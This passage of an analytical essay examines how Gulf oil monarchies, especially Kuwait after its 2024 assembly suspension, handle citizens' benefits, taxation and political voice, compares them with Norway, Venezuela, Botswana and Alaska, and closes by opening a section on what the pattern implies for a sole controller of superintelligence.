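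Since 2024 Kuwait has been governed more like the Emirates, which tests Herb's argument. If the assembly was holding the economy back, growth outside oil should pick up without it. A Gulf House analysis written more than a year after the suspension still described economic development as stagnant. That was too early to judge, and the war with Iran has since made any comparison difficult.

### Who still counts as Kuwaiti?

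While the assembly has been closed, the government has also withdrawn nationality from more than 50,000 people, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*. That is about one Kuwaiti in thirty. At least 26,000 were women who had become citizens by marriage. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* estimates that more than 60,000 citizens and their extended families have suffered. The exact number is unclear because the government stopped publishing regular figures in September 2025.

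The government says it is correcting fraud, and some cases support this. One Saudi man used forged Kuwaiti nationality to get a job at the justice ministry and collected 315,000 dinars, about a million dollars. But the campaign to revoke citizenship extends far beyond forgers, to women who acquired theirs through marriage as far back as 1987 and to 681 people who received theirs for services to the country. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* reports that one set of decrees in the official gazette in 2026 named 2,192 people without giving specific legal grounds.

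Those affected have little chance of challenging the decision. Decree-Law 52, published in 2026, classifies nationality decisions as sovereign acts that courts may not review, according to *Kuwait issues major amendments to citizenship law under new decree* (Pavithran, 2026). The decree also treats the children of naturalised citizens as naturalised, with some exceptions.

In August the emir took the vote away from naturalised Kuwaitis, who until then could vote 30 years after becoming citizens but couldn't stand for election. The Straits Times' *Kuwait strips naturalised citizens of voting rights* reports that they may not vote, stand for election or be appointed to any parliamentary body. Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) identifies the new rule as Decree-Law 79. Together with the earlier decree, it could exclude whole families for good, because descendants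 of naturalised citizens now count as naturalised in perpetuity, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate*.

Saving money is unlikely to be the main motive. The average national may receive roughly $37,000 a year from the state. Ending those payments to 50,000 people would save only $1.85 billion, about 2.5 per cent of state spending, and many of them probably received much less than the average. Analysts told the news agency AFP that the policy might be meant to restrict nationality to people with blood ties to Kuwait and to trim the electorate. In the 1970s and 1980s, governments had naturalised people to gain political support, so the ruling family has both enlarged and reduced the electorate when it suited the government of the day.

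### Will the assembly return?

More than a year after the suspension, the committee of experts had submitted nothing, although its deadline was six months. No draft constitution or election date had appeared by mid-November 2026. The emir still makes laws by decree, and by October the year's numbering had reached 121. Decree 121 protects people from losing their only home when the co-owners want to sell it, according to Kuwait News' *وزير العدل* (2026). No elected member debated this law, though it may well be sensible.

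The present suspension is not yet unusually long. The two previous ones lasted about five and six years, and both ended with the constitution unamended. Most Kuwaitis still consider an assembly necessary, according to opinion polls reported by Gulf House. Decree-Law 79 may also be a sign that the emir expects elections some day, since he would otherwise have no reason to decide who can vote. Gulf House had predicted that a reformed system might limit the vote to Kuwaitis of founding stock and leave the choice of crown prince to the emir alone.

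If the assembly comes back on those terms, it will be weaker, with a smaller electorate and without several of its best-known politicians. In the past, the Iraqi threat made the rulers concede more. The war with Iran has not had the same effect, although missiles and drones hit Kuwait, probably in part because the ruling family stayed in control of the country this time and did not need its opponents to vouch for it abroad. On 12 November 2026, Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (2026) marked the constitution's anniversary by calling it the social contract between ruler and people, while seven of its articles were still fully or partly suspended.

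### Did the benefits change?

Kuwaitis who have kept their nationality seem to receive much the same as before. The 2026/27 budget sets aside only about 3 per cent more for pay than the state spent two years earlier, a rise probably smaller than inflation. The state is still making small savings. In November 2026, for example, Al-Anba reported that the education ministry was cutting its supervisory posts from 845 to 613. The assembly may have caused some of the earlier growth in spending, but the emir has not used his freedom from it to make deep cuts in pay or subsidies.

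This weakens the government's case. Officials had blamed the assembly for blocking reform of salaries and energy prices, and the emir can now change both by decree. He did let the government borrow, which the assembly had delayed for years. Borrowing helps him keep paying citizens, whereas cutting salaries would upset them. Fear of public anger therefore still limits him somewhat, even without an assembly to voice that anger.

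Under the authoritarian bargain model, a ruler who takes away citizens' political voice must pay them more, unless opposition has become riskier or less likely to succeed. Mishal has taken away political voice without any visible increase in benefits. The prosecutions and withdrawals of citizenship have made opposition riskier, which fits the model, but many Kuwaitis may have been tired of the assembly and wanted no compensation for losing it.

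Middle East Eye reports that as many as two thirds of those who lost their nationality are divorced or widowed women who had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. Many are now stateless and shut out of schools, state jobs, property ownership and health care. The government can now withdraw citizenship, and the benefits with it, without having to defend the decision in court, so it can make each family's share less secure even if the benefits stay as generous as ever.

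## What becomes of the benefits when oil income falls?

When oil income has fallen, Gulf rulers have raised petrol and electricity prices for nationals, taxed their shopping and sometimes cut their allowances. They have protected basic state salaries most, and have reversed some cuts once oil income recovered. They have not offered citizens more say in government in exchange.

Most of the evidence comes from two shocks. The price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in January 2016. In 2026 the war with Iran kept much of the Gulf's oil and gas from reaching customers.

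### The cuts after 2014

Daoud recalls that in 2015 Saudi Arabia was about two years from going "completely broke". The government made cuts, softened or reversed some of them, and cut again when the pandemic reduced demand for oil:

| Saudi Arabia | What the government took | What it gave back |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2015** | Raised petrol prices by half or more, and charged more for electricity and water | |
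| **September 2016** | Cancelled many civil servants' allowances | Restored them in April 2017 |
| **January 2018** | Introduced value-added tax (VAT) at 5 per cent and raised petrol prices again | Within days, ordered 1,000 riyals a month for state employees |
| **Mid-2020** | Raised VAT to 15 per cent and ended the 1,000-riyal payment | |
| **July 2021** | | Capped petrol prices |

The changes of 2020 raised the monthly VAT of a family that spent 10,000 riyals a month on taxed goods from 500 riyals to 1,500. If the family had a state salary, it also lost the monthly payment of 1,000 riyals, which left it 2,000 riyals ($533) a month worse off within weeks.

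Even so, the government took the most care of its own employees. Saudis in private jobs had to rely on the Citizen's Account, the cash programme for households, and foreigners paid the same tax but received nothing. Soldiers and civil servants are the people a king most needs to keep content, which may be why they got their money back so quickly.

Other Gulf governments also reduced subsidies. The Emirates let petrol prices follow the world market from August 2015, and Oman did the same from January 2016, though it capped the price of the cheaper grade after public complaints.

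### The war of 2026

In 2026 the price of oil rose, but several Gulf states could not ship their oil. Oil and gas production in the worst-affected Gulf countries fell from 33 million barrels a day in February to about 19 million in May, according to IMF figures in The National's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026). By September crude shipments had recovered to more than three quarters of their pre-war level. Even so, the IMF expected the six monarchies' combined budget deficit to grow from 0.8 to 2.3 per cent of GDP.

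The damage varied with each country's access to the sea outside the Strait of Hormuz. The growth forecasts below are from the World Bank, as reported in The National's *World Bank says Middle East economy to contract 2.1% in 2026* (2026). The budget estimates are from the consultancy Capital Economics, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (2026).

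| | Economic growth in 2026 | Budget balance compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Oman** | 3.1% | Better |
| **United Arab Emirates** | −1.6% | Better |
| **Saudi Arabia** | −2.0% | Worse by about 2% of GDP |
| **Bahrain** | Below zero | Worse by about 5% of GDP |
| **Kuwait** | −14.6% | Worse by about 5% of GDP |
| **Qatar** | −20.9% | Worse by up to 10% of GDP |

Qatar's oil and gas income in the second quarter was 97 per cent lower than a year earlier. A state without savings would have had to stop paying people. Qatar ordered ministries and agencies to cut spending by up to 30 per cent, according to three unnamed sources in a Financial Times report relayed by The Yeshiva World in *Qatar Slashes Government Spending As Hormuz Crisis Hammers Gas Revenue*. It is unclear how much of that cut falls on pay.

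Saudi Arabia kept petrol prices steady for consumers while world prices rose, so its subsidy bill increased sharply, as Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s sizable deficit is a risk worth taking* explains. In Kuwait, the economist Mohammed Al-Qattan told Alhurra, a US-funded Arabic-language broadcaster, that any cuts could begin with new and non-essential projects. A new law also allows the Kuwaiti government to borrow from the Future Generations Fund, which holds savings meant for later generations. No elected member voted on the law because the assembly was closed.

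Bahrain has much less to fall back on, with limited savings and heavy debts. It received help from the Emirates in April. Capital Economics thinks that without its neighbours' support, Bahrain would have to devalue its currency and would probably default.

Benefits were therefore safest where the ruler had saved most, and the Gulf funds deserve credit for that. But savings can only cover a temporary loss. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) argues that the war is also speeding up the world's move to electricity, which will permanently lower oil revenue, while straining the reserves meant to pay for the adjustment.

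### Did the new taxes bring representation?

If rulers escape demands for representation by not taxing people, they should face such demands when they start. The Gulf has been running this experiment since 2018:

| | New taxes | Change in citizens' voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | VAT at 5% (2018), then 15% (2020) | None; the king still appoints the national consultative council |
| **United Arab Emirates** | VAT at 5% (2018), company tax at 9% (2023) | None; the national council still only advises |
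| **Bahrain** | VAT at 5% (2019), then 10% (2022) | None; parliament approved the tax after the state had banned the main opposition groups |
| **Oman** | VAT at 5% (2021), income tax from 2028 | None; the sultan still issues laws by decree |
| **Qatar** | No VAT | Held its first elections to the advisory council in 2021 and gave them up in 2024 |
| **Kuwait** | No VAT | The emir closed the elected assembly in 2024 |

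None of the four governments that introduced VAT conceded any power. Qatar, which had not introduced the tax, was the only one of the six to hold a new kind of election.

Oman's income tax could become a better test. Sultan Haitham issued it in June 2025, so Daoud's description of it as stalled is out of date. Times of Oman's *Royal Decree promulgates Personal Income Tax Law* (2025) records that the draft first went before the Council of Oman, which has an elected lower house. The council could discuss the tax, but the sultan made the final decision.

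From 1 January 2028, Oman will tax the part of a person's taxable income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year at 5 per cent, according to KPMG's *Oman publishes the Personal Income Tax Law* (2025). The tax authority estimates that about 99 per cent of the population will be unaffected, Al Mukrashi reports in *Oman* (Gulf News).

One official aim of Oman's personal income tax is to reduce reliance on oil, according to Oman Observer's *Personal Income Tax Law to Take Effect in 2028* (2025). The war has made that less urgent, because Oman's oil terminals lie outside the strait. The energy newsletter MEES reports that the IMF expects Oman to run budget surpluses of 4.5 per cent of GDP in 2026 and 4.2 per cent in 2027. The sultan introduced the tax by decree and could postpone it the same way.

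These results don't refute the theory, because the rulers have relied mostly on a sales tax, which gives people little bargaining power. Foreigners also pay much of it, and an income tax on one person in a hundred creates few taxpayers. Experience so far suggests that a ruler can tax lightly without sharing power, but it is little guide to what would happen if he needed to take a quarter of his citizens' income.

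### Has the Gulf moved beyond oil?

Abdulkhaleq Abdulla claims that the Gulf is "post-oil and post-rentier" partly because he sees these reforms as dismantling the old welfare state. Daoud's reply, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2026, includes the oil price each government needs to balance its budget. Since 2016 that price has risen for the six countries together, though it has fallen for the Emirates, Oman and Qatar while rising for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain.

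The war mostly supports Daoud. Qatar's economy is expected to shrink by a fifth because it could not export oil and gas, which would not happen to an economy that had moved beyond them. Abdulla's case is stronger in the Emirates, and the IMF expected the Gulf's non-oil economy to contract by only 0.8 per cent. But the newer industries were vulnerable too. Middle East Eye's *Has US war on Iran killed the 'Gulf moment'?* agrees with Abdulla that the Gulf states owe their success to their place in world trade, and points out that this is why the war hurt them so much.

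Daoud also expects Gulf rulers to look for new rents before they share power. Bahrain's oil rents fell from about 30 per cent of GDP in the early 1990s to less than 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Over roughly the same period, the government reclaimed enough land from the sea to enlarge the country by 14 per cent, and sold some of it to foreign developers. Selling new land gives a ruler an alternative to cutting benefits or taxing citizens, but Bahrain still depends on its neighbours to pay its debts.

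### When oil output declines for good

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, are more hopeful about what follows a lasting decline. They studied 36 countries whose oil and gas output per person rose for at least five years, peaked, and then fell for at least ten. They followed each country from ten years before its peak to 20 years after, using the Varieties of Democracy index of electoral democracy, here converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Their model is

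score = the country's own average level + the trend shared by all 36 countries in that year + the effect of being a given number of years from the peak + chance

The last year before the peak serves as the baseline, so the results show how far countries moved from it once their own histories and the shared trend are taken out:

| Years from the peak | −10 | −5 | +2 | +5 | +10 | +15 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
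| **Democracy score compared with baseline** | −0.3 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +5.1 | +7.4 | +8.7 | +9.8 |

Scores did not move before the peak and rose steadily after it, which makes it less likely that the countries were already democratising. The gain after 15 years is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

The 22 countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points in 15 years. The 14 that peaked earlier gained about 8, which was not statistically significant. This fits Andersen and Ross's finding that oil mattered politically once governments, rather than foreign companies, collected the money. In the later group, the six largest producers per person gained about 20 points, but six countries are too few to show that they did better than the rest.

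Other changes fit the theory. Ten years after the peak, government revenue was lower by about 10 per cent of GDP. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Repression did not increase, and after a decade it fell. The study also suggests that rulers who lose oil money may have to raise taxes, and cites J. L. Weigel's finding that people in a Congolese city took more part in politics when the state tried to tax them. Officials there went from house to house, so residents could refuse to pay, unlike shoppers charged VAT.

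The study's most striking result is that 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic ten years after the peak than the shared trend predicted. A country whose score stayed at 20 would therefore count as a gainer if the trend had pointed to 17. Angola, the Republic of Congo and Oman are among those with the largest gains, yet Angola has had the same ruling party since independence, Congo's president took power by force in 1997 and still held it 25 years later, and Oman remains an absolute monarchy. The United States is also on the list, though its government never lived on oil rents.

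Hungary is also included, and it became a democracy when communism collapsed across eastern Europe. Andersen and colleagues looked for coups, wars and similar events around each peak and got much the same result after excluding 13 suspect cases, but these did not include Hungary, Romania or Albania. Leaving out any single country also made little difference, though the three together could still have affected the result.

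Another limit is that the gains are relative to other oil producers at different distances from their peaks. Compared with 106 countries that produce no oil, the post-1980 group had been falling behind until its peak and then stopped falling behind. Oil producers as a whole remained much less democratic than the rest of the world.

The study is weaker evidence about the Gulf than its sample suggests. It leaves out Kuwait. Output per person in the Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia peaked between 1972 and 1974, which puts them in the group without a significant gain. Saudi output per person fell after 1974 largely because the population grew, while the price of oil more than tripled by 1980. The king's oil income per subject was therefore still rising when the study counts Saudi Arabia as in decline.

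Andersen and colleagues published the study as a working paper of the Center for Global Development, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. Their explanation is plausible and consistent with Masi and Ricciuti's finding that several countries became less democratic after their oil discoveries peaked. Discoveries usually peak years before production does, so a ruler may tighten control while the money is still coming in and lose some of that control when the money runs down. The Republic of Congo did badly in one study and well in the other.

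Temporary falls in income seem to do less. *Pathways to instability* (Vlaskamp 2025) examined 29 oil-rich countries during the price slump of the 1980s, looking for combinations of features that went with instability. Every unstable country had little oil per person but depended on it heavily. Each also had a government that bought the loyalty of key groups, relatively generous public services, or considerable political freedom. Generous services can thus endanger a ruler who has to cut them, but probably not one as rich as the emir of Qatar. The study also counts coups and riots as instability, so it does not measure democratisation.

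Iraq's oil revenue fell repeatedly between 2014 and 2021, and a nationwide movement demanded a different political system. *The Coming Twilight of a Petrostate?* (2024) describes an abrupt return to business as usual when oil prices recovered.

### Benefits and entitlements

A benefit becomes an entitlement when the recipient can get someone other than the ruler to enforce it, such as a judge, an elected assembly or a union that can strike. Saudis had none of these when the government tripled VAT in 2020, and they could go to prison for complaining online.

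Kuwaitis were better placed to resist cuts in 2016, when their government raised petrol prices. Members of the assembly objected, and the government offered each citizen driver 75 free litres a month. The emir dissolved the assembly soon afterwards, but he had to hold an election, and the opposition won nearly half the seats. In 2024 Kuwaitis lost this means of resisting cuts. Those who have since lost their nationality, and their benefits with it, can't challenge the loss in court either.

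Legal entitlements are not always safer than benefits a ruler chooses to give. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, although Greeks could vote and sue. Voters removed governments, and in 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled some of the cuts unconstitutional, but the state still lacked the money. Gulf rulers, by contrast, have paid state salaries for decades with few interruptions. A national could reasonably prefer to depend on a rich ruler who has paid reliably rather than on a poor democracy that is legally bound to pay.

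That habit lasts only while the ruler has the money and a reason to pay. If oil income fell permanently, nationals would have to win a say in government from a ruler with less to share and more reason to keep what was left. Andersen and colleagues' results suggest they might make progress, but slowly, since the average gain was about nine points out of 100 in 15 years.

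## Does it matter whether democracy comes before the oil?

The order probably matters, though less simply than the contrast between Norway and the Gulf suggests. Democracies that were working well before oil money arrived have mostly survived it, and rulers who already controlled the money have rarely given up that control. But some countries had a parliament before they had oil and still lost the parliament. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether anyone could stop the ruler from spending the money as he liked when it began to arrive.

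### Norway and the Gulf

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814. In 1884 its parliament, the Storting, forced the king to accept ministers who had its support, and by 1913 nearly all adults could vote. In 1963 the government declared that the state owned whatever lay under the seabed off its coast. Drillers found the first large oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969, so the income went into a budget that the Storting had controlled for generations.

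In the Gulf, the oil companies dealt with rulers and paid them, and no representative body had a claim to the money. King Ibn Saud signed a concession in 1933, and the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar followed in 1934 and 1935. Kuwait came closest to having democracy before oil, as Norway did, because its merchants' short-lived legislative council met in 1938, the year drillers struck oil there. By the time Kuwaitis elected a National Assembly in 1963, the ruling family had been receiving oil income for 17 years.

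### How Norway governs its oil money

The Norwegian state owns the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026), Norway's parliament passed the law that governs the fund, the finance ministry is responsible for it, and Norges Bank, the central bank, invests it entirely outside Norway under the ministry's instructions. The bank's investment arm says in its *Strategy 25 close out report* that it manages the money on behalf of the Norwegian people, but individuals do not own shares they could cash in.

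The Storting decides how much oil money to spend when it votes on the budget. If the state earns more from oil and gas than the budget uses, it puts the difference into the fund, and if it earns less, it withdraws money. In the first half of 2026 it paid in 94 billion kroner. Since the first deposit in 1996 it has paid in 6,285 billion and taken out 687 billion.

A spending rule has guided these votes since 2001. Governments aim to spend no more, over time, than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. They may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom.

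The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.35 trillion at the conversion in Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026), or about $420,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Three per cent of the fund is 660 billion kroner, or about $12,600 per resident a year. The fund lost slightly more than that, 670 billion kroner, in the third quarter of 2026, which shows why the rule applies over several years instead of one.

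The rule is a political agreement that a majority in the Storting could abandon at any time. Norwegians can see what the fund owns because it publishes all its investments, whereas Kuwait keeps even the size of its funds secret. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, but its governments still borrowed against future oil income and spent freely in the 1970s. The state did not make its first deposit in the fund until 27 years after the Ekofisk discovery.

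Norway now looks a little like a rentier state. About two thirds of its sovereign wealth fund's value comes from investment returns, and the fund owns on average 1.5 per cent of every listed company in the world, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*. By Daoud's reasoning about Gulf funds, income from those holdings is rent, just as oil revenue is. But Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government depends on them for most of its revenue.

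### Institutions that decide whether a windfall helps

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, explain why resource-rich countries differ by looking at what ambitious people choose to do. In their model, entrepreneurs can either run businesses or become "grabbers", who live by capturing resource income, for instance through corruption. Each business helps the others by creating demand for their goods. A country's institutions determine how much of the resource income a grabber can get compared with someone who runs a business.

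An invented example shows how a windfall can make a country poorer. There are ten entrepreneurs, and if n of them run businesses, each business earns 5 + n/2. With bad institutions, the grabbers split all the oil income among themselves. With good ones, everybody gets an equal share. People change occupation until neither choice pays better:

| | Oil income | Businesses | Grabbers | Each person earns | Total income |
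|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No oil** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| **Some oil, bad institutions** | 18 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 90 |
| **More oil, bad institutions** | 32 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| **More oil, good institutions** | 32 | 10 | 0 | 13.2 | 132 |

In the third row, oil brings in 32 but total income falls by 20. Four people have closed their businesses, and the six who remain have fewer customers. Even the grabbers earn less than they did without oil.

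Institutions don't have to be perfect to prevent this. Nobody becomes a grabber if a business owner's share of the oil income, as a fraction of a grabber's, is at least

oil income ÷ (oil income + total profits if everyone ran a business)

With oil income of 18, the fraction is 15 per cent (18 ÷ 118), and with 32 it is 24 per cent (32 ÷ 132). Institutions that could cope with a small discovery may therefore fail after a large one.

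Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on the growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 and estimated that

effect of resource exports on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

where exports are a share of national income. If that share rises by ten percentage points, a country with a score of 0.4 loses about 0.8 points of growth a year. The harm disappears at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached, among them Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States.

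This supports the view that a country should have good institutions before a windfall, but those institutions need not be democratic. The score combines the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. An autocracy with honest courts could do well on it. The result also became weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when African countries were left out, and none of the 42 big resource exporters plotted is a Gulf monarchy.

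### Why rulers rarely give up control afterwards

Their model takes institutions as given. In a companion paper, *Cursed by resources or institutions?* (2005), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik consider whether resource income also damages institutions, in which case badly governed countries would suffer twice. In *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (2013), Wiens argues that resource income can do harm just by removing a ruler's reasons to improve institutions.

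In Wiens's model, a ruler makes concessions to people only if he needs their support and they have an alternative that leaves them no worse off, such as backing a rival, moving their money abroad or rebelling. An army officer may be essential to the ruler but have no alternative, because any new ruler would shoot him. A voter who prefers the challenger can back him, but the ruler hardly needs a single vote. If the elite and ordinary citizens both meet these conditions, the ruler serves whichever group's support is worth more to him.

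People with this kind of leverage have little reason to trust a promise that the ruler could break next year. To win their cooperation, he may have to give them some control over future decisions, for instance through a parliament that approves taxes. Wiens thinks this is how rulers come to accept lasting limits on their power.

Oil income weakens citizens' position because the ruler no longer needs their taxes. He has less reason to make promises or to create institutions that make them believable. Owners of mines and wells also can't threaten to move them elsewhere. In an established democracy, elections give citizens both kinds of leverage even if the state doesn't need their money, because politicians need their votes and they can vote for somebody else.

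Wiens argues informally that oil reduces citizens' leverage, while the formal model shows only what follows once they have lost it. The model also allows for exceptions, because a ruler with plenty of oil may need people for other reasons, as Kuwait's emir did when Iraq threatened him in 1961. On Wiens's reasoning, a concession like the Kuwaiti assembly is secure only while the ruler needs something from citizens or they can stop him from withdrawing it, and by 2024 neither condition held in Kuwait.

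### What happens when prices rise

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, studied how windfalls affect countries that are already democracies or autocracies. They identified the main export of each of 131 countries and followed its world price from 1962 to 2009. The main export was oil for 30 of the countries, and goods such as coffee, wood or copper for the others. Few countries are big enough to influence a world price, so politics at home is unlikely to have caused the price changes.

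They then tested whether price rises over the previous three years changed a country's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to +10. They allowed for each country's own trend and for changes that affected the whole world. The effect depended on the system already in place:

- In democracies, price rises made no detectable difference.
- In weak autocracies, with scores around −2, a 10 per cent rise lowered the score by 1.65 points in the long run.
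- In firmer autocracies, around −6, it lowered the score by about 0.8 points.
- In the most entrenched, such as Saudi Arabia, it did almost nothing.

Kazakhstan is one of their examples of a regime that became more authoritarian. The oil price doubled in the three years before 2002, when President Nursultan Nazarbayev imposed strict conditions on political parties. The number of legal parties dropped from 19 to 8 within a year, and the country's score fell from −4 to −6.

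In Caselli and Tesei's explanation, a higher price makes power worth more, so a ruler spends more on keeping it, but each extra dollar buys less security than the one before. A ruler who already faces no opposition therefore gains little by adding police. The scale itself could also produce the pattern, because countries already at −10, such as Saudi Arabia, can't score any lower. But weak autocracies still reacted more than firm ones when Caselli and Tesei left out countries at the ends of the scale.

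Scores adjust slowly in the paper's estimates, so a 10 per cent price rise lowers a weak autocracy's score by only about a tenth of a point in the first year. The full long-run effect of 1.65 points seems to require prices to keep rising for many years. The 30 oil exporters alone were too few to confirm that weak and firm autocracies reacted differently. The finding about democracies covers only ordinary price changes. In the paper's model, a large enough windfall could turn a democracy into an autocracy, but the paper does not test this.

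### Venezuela, Botswana and Alaska

Other countries don't fit the contrast between Norway and the Gulf as neatly:

| | Elected government | Oil or diamonds | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | Parliamentary government from 1884 | Large oil find in 1969 | Still a democracy |
| **Botswana** | First general election in 1965 | Diamond find in 1967 | Still a democracy |
| **Alaska** | US state from 1959 | Large oil find in 1968 | Still a democracy |
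| **Trinidad and Tobago** | Independent democracy from 1962 | Commercial oil from 1908 | Still a democracy |
| **Venezuela** | Lasting democracy from 1958 | Large oil exports from the 1920s | Democracy broke down after 1999 |
| **Kuwait** | Elected assembly from 1963 | Oil find in 1938, exports from 1946 | Emir closed the assembly in 2024 |
| **Iran** | First parliament in 1906 | Oil find in 1908 | Shahs made parliament powerless |

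Venezuela had oil long before it had a lasting democracy, yet for forty years from 1958 Venezuelans voted governments in and out while the state relied on oil revenue. This seemed to show that the order didn't matter. Wiens does not accept Venezuela as an exception, because its elected presidents faced few restraints. The president was usually the only elected official involved in making policy. State agencies did most of the spending, but the president appointed their boards and Congress did not oversee their budgets.

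When the oil price collapsed in the early 1980s, Venezuela's government had no broad tax base to fall back on. It borrowed heavily, and the debt crisis that followed helped discredit the established parties. In 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup. Oil rose from about $10 a barrel in early 1999 to more than $100 in 2008. Chávez dismissed some 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike and paid for popular programmes partly from funds outside the normal budget. In 2017 the government of his successor, Nicolás Maduro, stripped an opposition-controlled parliament of its remaining powers.

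Falling oil income helped to destroy the old party system, and rising income helped the new president to entrench himself. His early years in power fit poorly with the finding that windfalls do not affect democracies, although that finding is an average and one country can differ from it. Mehlum and colleagues also place Venezuela in the better half of their resource exporters for institutional quality, yet name it as one of the economies that did badly.

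Explaining Venezuela by weak institutions risks circular reasoning, since institutions can always be called weak after they fail. Wiens mostly avoids this by pointing to a specific weakness, Congress's lack of control over the agencies' budgets, which an observer could have noticed in 1970.

Botswana held its first general election in 1965, became independent in 1966 and found diamonds in 1967. The diamonds lay on the land of the Bangwato, and the country's first president, Seretse Khama, was heir to their chieftaincy, but a 1967 law gave the country's mineral rights to the whole nation. Wiens points out that the government came to rely on diamonds only in the early 1970s, in reply to scholars who had counted Botswana among the countries that became democratic during or after a resource boom. According to Mehlum and colleagues, diamonds supplied 40 per cent of GDP, and Botswana had grown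 faster than any other country since 1965.

Botswana's democracy was only a few years old when the diamond money arrived, which suggests that a country doesn't need generations to prepare for a windfall. The same party won every election until 2024, so nobody could be sure how strong the democracy was. That year the party lost during a slump in diamond sales, and the president accepted defeat. A ruling party probably finds it easier to give up power when income is falling.

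Alaska shows what voters may do with oil money when they control it. The state sold drilling leases for $900 million in 1969 and spent most of the money within a few years. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that reserves at least a quarter of mineral royalties for a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature may not spend. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every long-term resident, children included, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Many foreigners with permanent residence can claim the dividend, whereas most benefits in the Gulf are reserved for citizens.

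The dividend has not been secure. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after oil income collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature could decide how much to pay. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment. He couldn't persuade the legislature, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

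Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, and its voters kept control of the state. People who can already vote may therefore not need to pay much tax to keep their influence, even if taxation helped earlier generations elsewhere win it. But Alaska is part of the United States, whose constitution and courts would stop a governor from cancelling elections, so its example is weak evidence about what oil would do to democracy in an independent country.

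### How much of the difference is timing?

In 1969, Norway differed from the Gulf in almost every way that political scientists think favours democracy. It was already fairly rich and had strong unions, a competent civil service and a population used to paying taxes. The Gulf's small sheikhdoms had little administration, and Britain protected their ruling families. Sweden and Denmark are as democratic as Norway with little or no oil, so Norway would probably be a democracy today no matter when it found oil. The conditions that made Norway democratic before the oil may also have kept it democratic afterwards, in which case the timing of the discovery doesn't by itself explain the outcome.

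To explain Norway, Caselli and Tesei suggest that its politicians get less out of holding office or that its citizens are readier to resist abuses of power. Neither explanation depends on whether democracy came before the oil, and either could have been true for centuries.

The argument that timing matters is stronger when it doesn't rest on comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia. Caselli and Tesei followed each country over time, so lasting differences between countries can't explain their result. Wiens and colleagues' study of transitions to and from democracy also supports this argument. Neither study shows what would have happened to a particular country if it had found oil fifty years earlier or later.

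Parliaments without real power have been little protection. Iran elected its first parliament two years before drillers struck oil, but within twenty years an army officer, Reza Khan, had made himself shah and reduced it to a formality. Oil income was still too small to explain his rise, but when it grew, no independent parliament remained to control the money. Iraq's parliament also met before the country's first great oil find, and Libya's king banned political parties seven years before the first great find there.

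When a government starts to collect large rents may also matter more than when the oil is discovered. Trinidad and Tobago had produced oil for half a century before independence, but its government became rich from it only after the price rises of the 1970s. By then the country had been a democracy for more than a decade. This fits Andersen and Ross's argument that oil had little effect on politics while foreign companies kept most of the profit.

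Haber and Menaldo counted seven countries that became democratic during or after a resource boom: Venezuela, Botswana, Ecuador, Mexico, Mongolia, Peru and Russia. Botswana doesn't belong on the list if Wiens is right about the dates, and Venezuela and Russia have since returned to autocracy. Without those three, four remain, all with far less resource income per person than Kuwait or Qatar. No Gulf ruler has permanently given an elected body control of the oil money, but the six monarchies have influenced and protected one another, so they are closer to one example than to six.

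## What would the pattern predict for a sole controller of superintelligence?

The oil states suggest that a person who alone controlled a superintelligence might well share its output but would have little reason to share power. How long the sharing lasted and what conditions came with it would depend on why the controller did it. Most writers who have compared AI with oil, though, had in mind many governments and companies replacing workers with AI, and some of their conclusions change if there is only one controller.

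### Who has compared AI with oil?

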